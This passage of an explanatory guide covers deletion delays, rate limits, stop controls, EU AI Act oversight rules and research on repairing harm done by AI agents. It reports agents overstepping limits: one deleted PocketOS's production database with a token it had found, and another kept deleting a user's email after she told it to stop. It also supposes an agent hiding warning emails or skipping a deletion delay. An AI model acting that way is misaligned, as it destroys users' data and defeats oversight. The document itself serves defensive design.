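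Copying a large database takes time and storage. A staged email can't get a reply, so the agent may have to wait for approval before continuing. The overseer also has to review a whole batch at once, which has the same problems as reviewing a long plan. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory offered any way to roll back changes.

### What Railway changed after the PocketOS loss

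When the agent deleted PocketOS's database, Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API removed them at once. Abdelwahab writes that the API now keeps them for 48 hours too. Railway now also delays deleting the volumes' backups, which had appeared to vanish along with PocketOS's volume. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) attributes the change to this incident. The change delays deletion, but the API still accepts the request without anyone's approval.

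Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains how the delay works for changes made in the dashboard:

1. The server checks that the user may make the change. For a destructive change, the user must be an administrator and pass two-factor authentication if they have set it up.
2. The server records when it will delete the volume and emails the administrators.
3. It waits for a cancellation or the end of the 48 hours.
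4. If somebody cancels, it restores the volume. Otherwise it permanently deletes the data.

If this process fails, the software clears the deletion date and reports the error, so the data stays in place. But the published code deletes the volume immediately if the request doesn't ask for a delay or lacks certain details, such as the user. Delaying by default would be safer.

If the API had had this protection, Crane could have recovered the database from a link in an email. PocketOS would probably still have had an outage, though a shorter one. Railway explains in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* that a volume awaiting deletion is frozen, so applications can't use it normally.

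A 48-hour window for undoing a deletion isn't always long enough. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 pm on Friday, the window closes at 6 pm on Sunday, which may be before anyone reads their work email. An agent with access to an administrator's inbox could also archive the emailed warning, so builders should send such warnings somewhere the agent can't reach.

Railway's deletion delay has caused other problems for customers. One deleted a service and couldn't install it again because the retained volume still counted towards their limit, according to the support thread *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*. Railway replied that customers can't force an early deletion. An option to do so would have helped this customer, but it would need its own safeguard to stop an agent from using it to skip the delay.

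In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, kept repeating a deletion because the software reported success while the volume remained in the list. The customer suggested a message saying the volume was queued for deletion and would remain for 48 hours. An agent could easily make the same mistake and look for a more forceful command.

The delay also doesn't cover every way of destroying data. After *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) reported the loss of a database, Railway explained that the 48-hour delay applies to deleting a volume but not to wiping its contents. A builder who adds a delay has to find every command that can destroy the same data.

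### Limiting how many actions run per minute

A rate limit helps when an agent does harm through many small actions. If it takes five minutes to stop an agent that deletes one email per second, 300 emails will be gone. A limit of ten deletions a minute reduces this to about 50, but a legitimate cleanup of 2,000 emails then takes 3 hours and 20 minutes.

A rate limit has to count the items affected, because a single call may "trash everything older than 15 February". If the agent can start helper agents, it and its helpers have to share one limit. A builder can reduce the delay by exempting actions that only read data, or by raising the limit once the overseer has checked the first batch. A rate limit wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted with one request.

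### What a stop control needs

A stop command shouldn't have to wait behind other messages to the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, an ordinary message sent during a run reaches the model by default only after the current tool calls finish. A stop command takes a separate route. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists phrases that abort a run when one of them is the user's whole message, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue typed in February.

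"Stop deleting my email" isn't on the list of stop phrases, so a button would be safer. Replit's software-building agent has a pause button that bypasses any queued messages.

The stop also has to cover work that hasn't started. OpenClaw cancels queued tasks before it aborts the current one, so that the next task can't begin in between. But its documentation tells users to ask the agent to stop any program it has left running in the background, which is no use if the agent is misbehaving.

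*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) specifies that after a stop, no new tool should start, the software should withdraw any open approval requests, and helper agents should stop too. The developers tested these rules on their own software, but one stop test failed once in ten runs and they couldn't find out why. The software also reported to the model that a request had been denied when the stop had closed it. Builders should test the stop many times, with tools running and approvals pending.

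Stopping the agent may not be enough if another program can still use its credentials. *The Law of Stop* warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. The stop control should therefore also revoke the agent's credentials at the services that accept them. This is much easier if every agent has its own credentials, since revoking a shared password could also halt other systems, such as payroll. Revoking the agent's own credentials wouldn't disable a token that the agent had found, as in the PocketOS case. Tokens that have limited permissions and expire quickly reduce this risk.

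A stop can't recall a request that a bank or server has already accepted. The software should list the calls that were in progress and check with each service what happened to them before resending any.

Hardware can have the same problem. tl-elliptec's *The stop() command* describes a motor controller whose stop command skips the queue but can't interrupt a move to a set position. A builder who needs to stop such a motor quickly has to send it short moves.

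Cutting a robot's power isn't necessarily safe. An arm without brakes may sag, and a gripper may drop what it is holding. It is usually better to slow the robot under control and keep the power on until it reaches a stable position. But if the arm is pressing someone's hand against a table, it should release the hand rather than hold still. The builder has to choose a safe resting state for each task and test it with the actual load. The robot also needs an emergency stop that works even when its software has crashed.

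### What the EU requires and when

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to halt a high-risk system safely and to override or reverse its output, as appropriate and proportionate. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* sets no limit on how long stopping may take.

These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to the following dates:

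- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I

Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The same regulation moved machinery, including most factory robots, out of the part of the Act that includes Article 14. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. An ordinary agent that tidies email or fixes code probably won't count as high-risk, so its builder can't rely on the law to specify a stop control.

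*The Law of Stop* examines forty AI governance instruments from five jurisdictions and finds that only seven have binding requirements for stopping an AI system. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop or when the system may start again.

### Repairing harm afterwards

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, built a system that checks for harm after each of an agent's actions, using rules that a developer writes in ordinary language. After running Python code, for example, the agent checks whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, it deletes the copy, looks for others and ends the task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

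The table gives average times with GPT-5 as the agent:

| Type of agent | Check for harm | Repair | Write a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 6.9 s | 10.5 s | 49 s |
| Simulated household robot | 8.6 s | 22.2 s | 94 s |
| Browser agent | 11.7 s | 25.9 s | 36 s |

The checks made safe tasks take 44% longer for the household robot and 40% longer for the browser agent. They raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, though the browser agent failed 27 of its 35 tasks for other reasons.

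AIR repaired the harm in 134 of 143 household incidents and 43 of 47 browser incidents. In coding, it repaired all 122 incidents in seven categories, such as untrusted installations. In the other 18 coding incidents, which included deleting sensitive files or posting them online, Xiao and colleagues counted the harm as irreversible and didn't attempt a repair. They wrote AIR's rules from the test sets' descriptions of the risks, so AIR would probably do worse with unfamiliar harms. When a language model wrote the rules, some included impossible repairs such as "restore deleted file".

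*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how an agent should choose between repairs. The researchers collected 1,130 comparisons of repair plans and found that people preferred quick, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. They then trained a small model to predict these preferences. For each of 50 test tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten repair plans, and the small model picked one to carry out.

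People preferred the resulting repairs to those of Claude alone an estimated 67% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often the repairs fully succeeded. The tests also began after the harm had been detected, and detection may be the harder part in practice. Agreement between two people comparing the same pair of plans was low (kappa of 0.15), so a builder can't assume that the user would have chosen the automatic repair.

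Repairs can also do damage. Restoring a database backup on Railway removes any newer backups, so the software first stages the restoration for review. An agent that has just caused harm should stop and get its repair plan approved, unless waiting would make things worse.

### Harms that no repair can reach

In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, an agent posts a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. The agent can delete the message and check who still has access, but anyone who has already read the spreadsheet will still know what it said. Some harms remain even after a quick response:

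| Harm | Possible response | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A leaked password | Change it | Anything an intruder did first |
| A leaked medical record | Ask recipients to delete it | Copies, and people who remember it |
| An email to the wrong customer | Send a correction | The customer may have acted on it |
| A payment to a fraudster | Ask the bank to recover it | The money may be gone |
| A robot crushes someone's hand | Release the hand and get medical help | The injury |

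Some actions need approval before the agent takes them. A 16-minute veto window might be acceptable for routine replies, but an email with medical records attached should wait until someone approves it, however long that takes. For a robot working near people, an automatic checker has to make most of these decisions.
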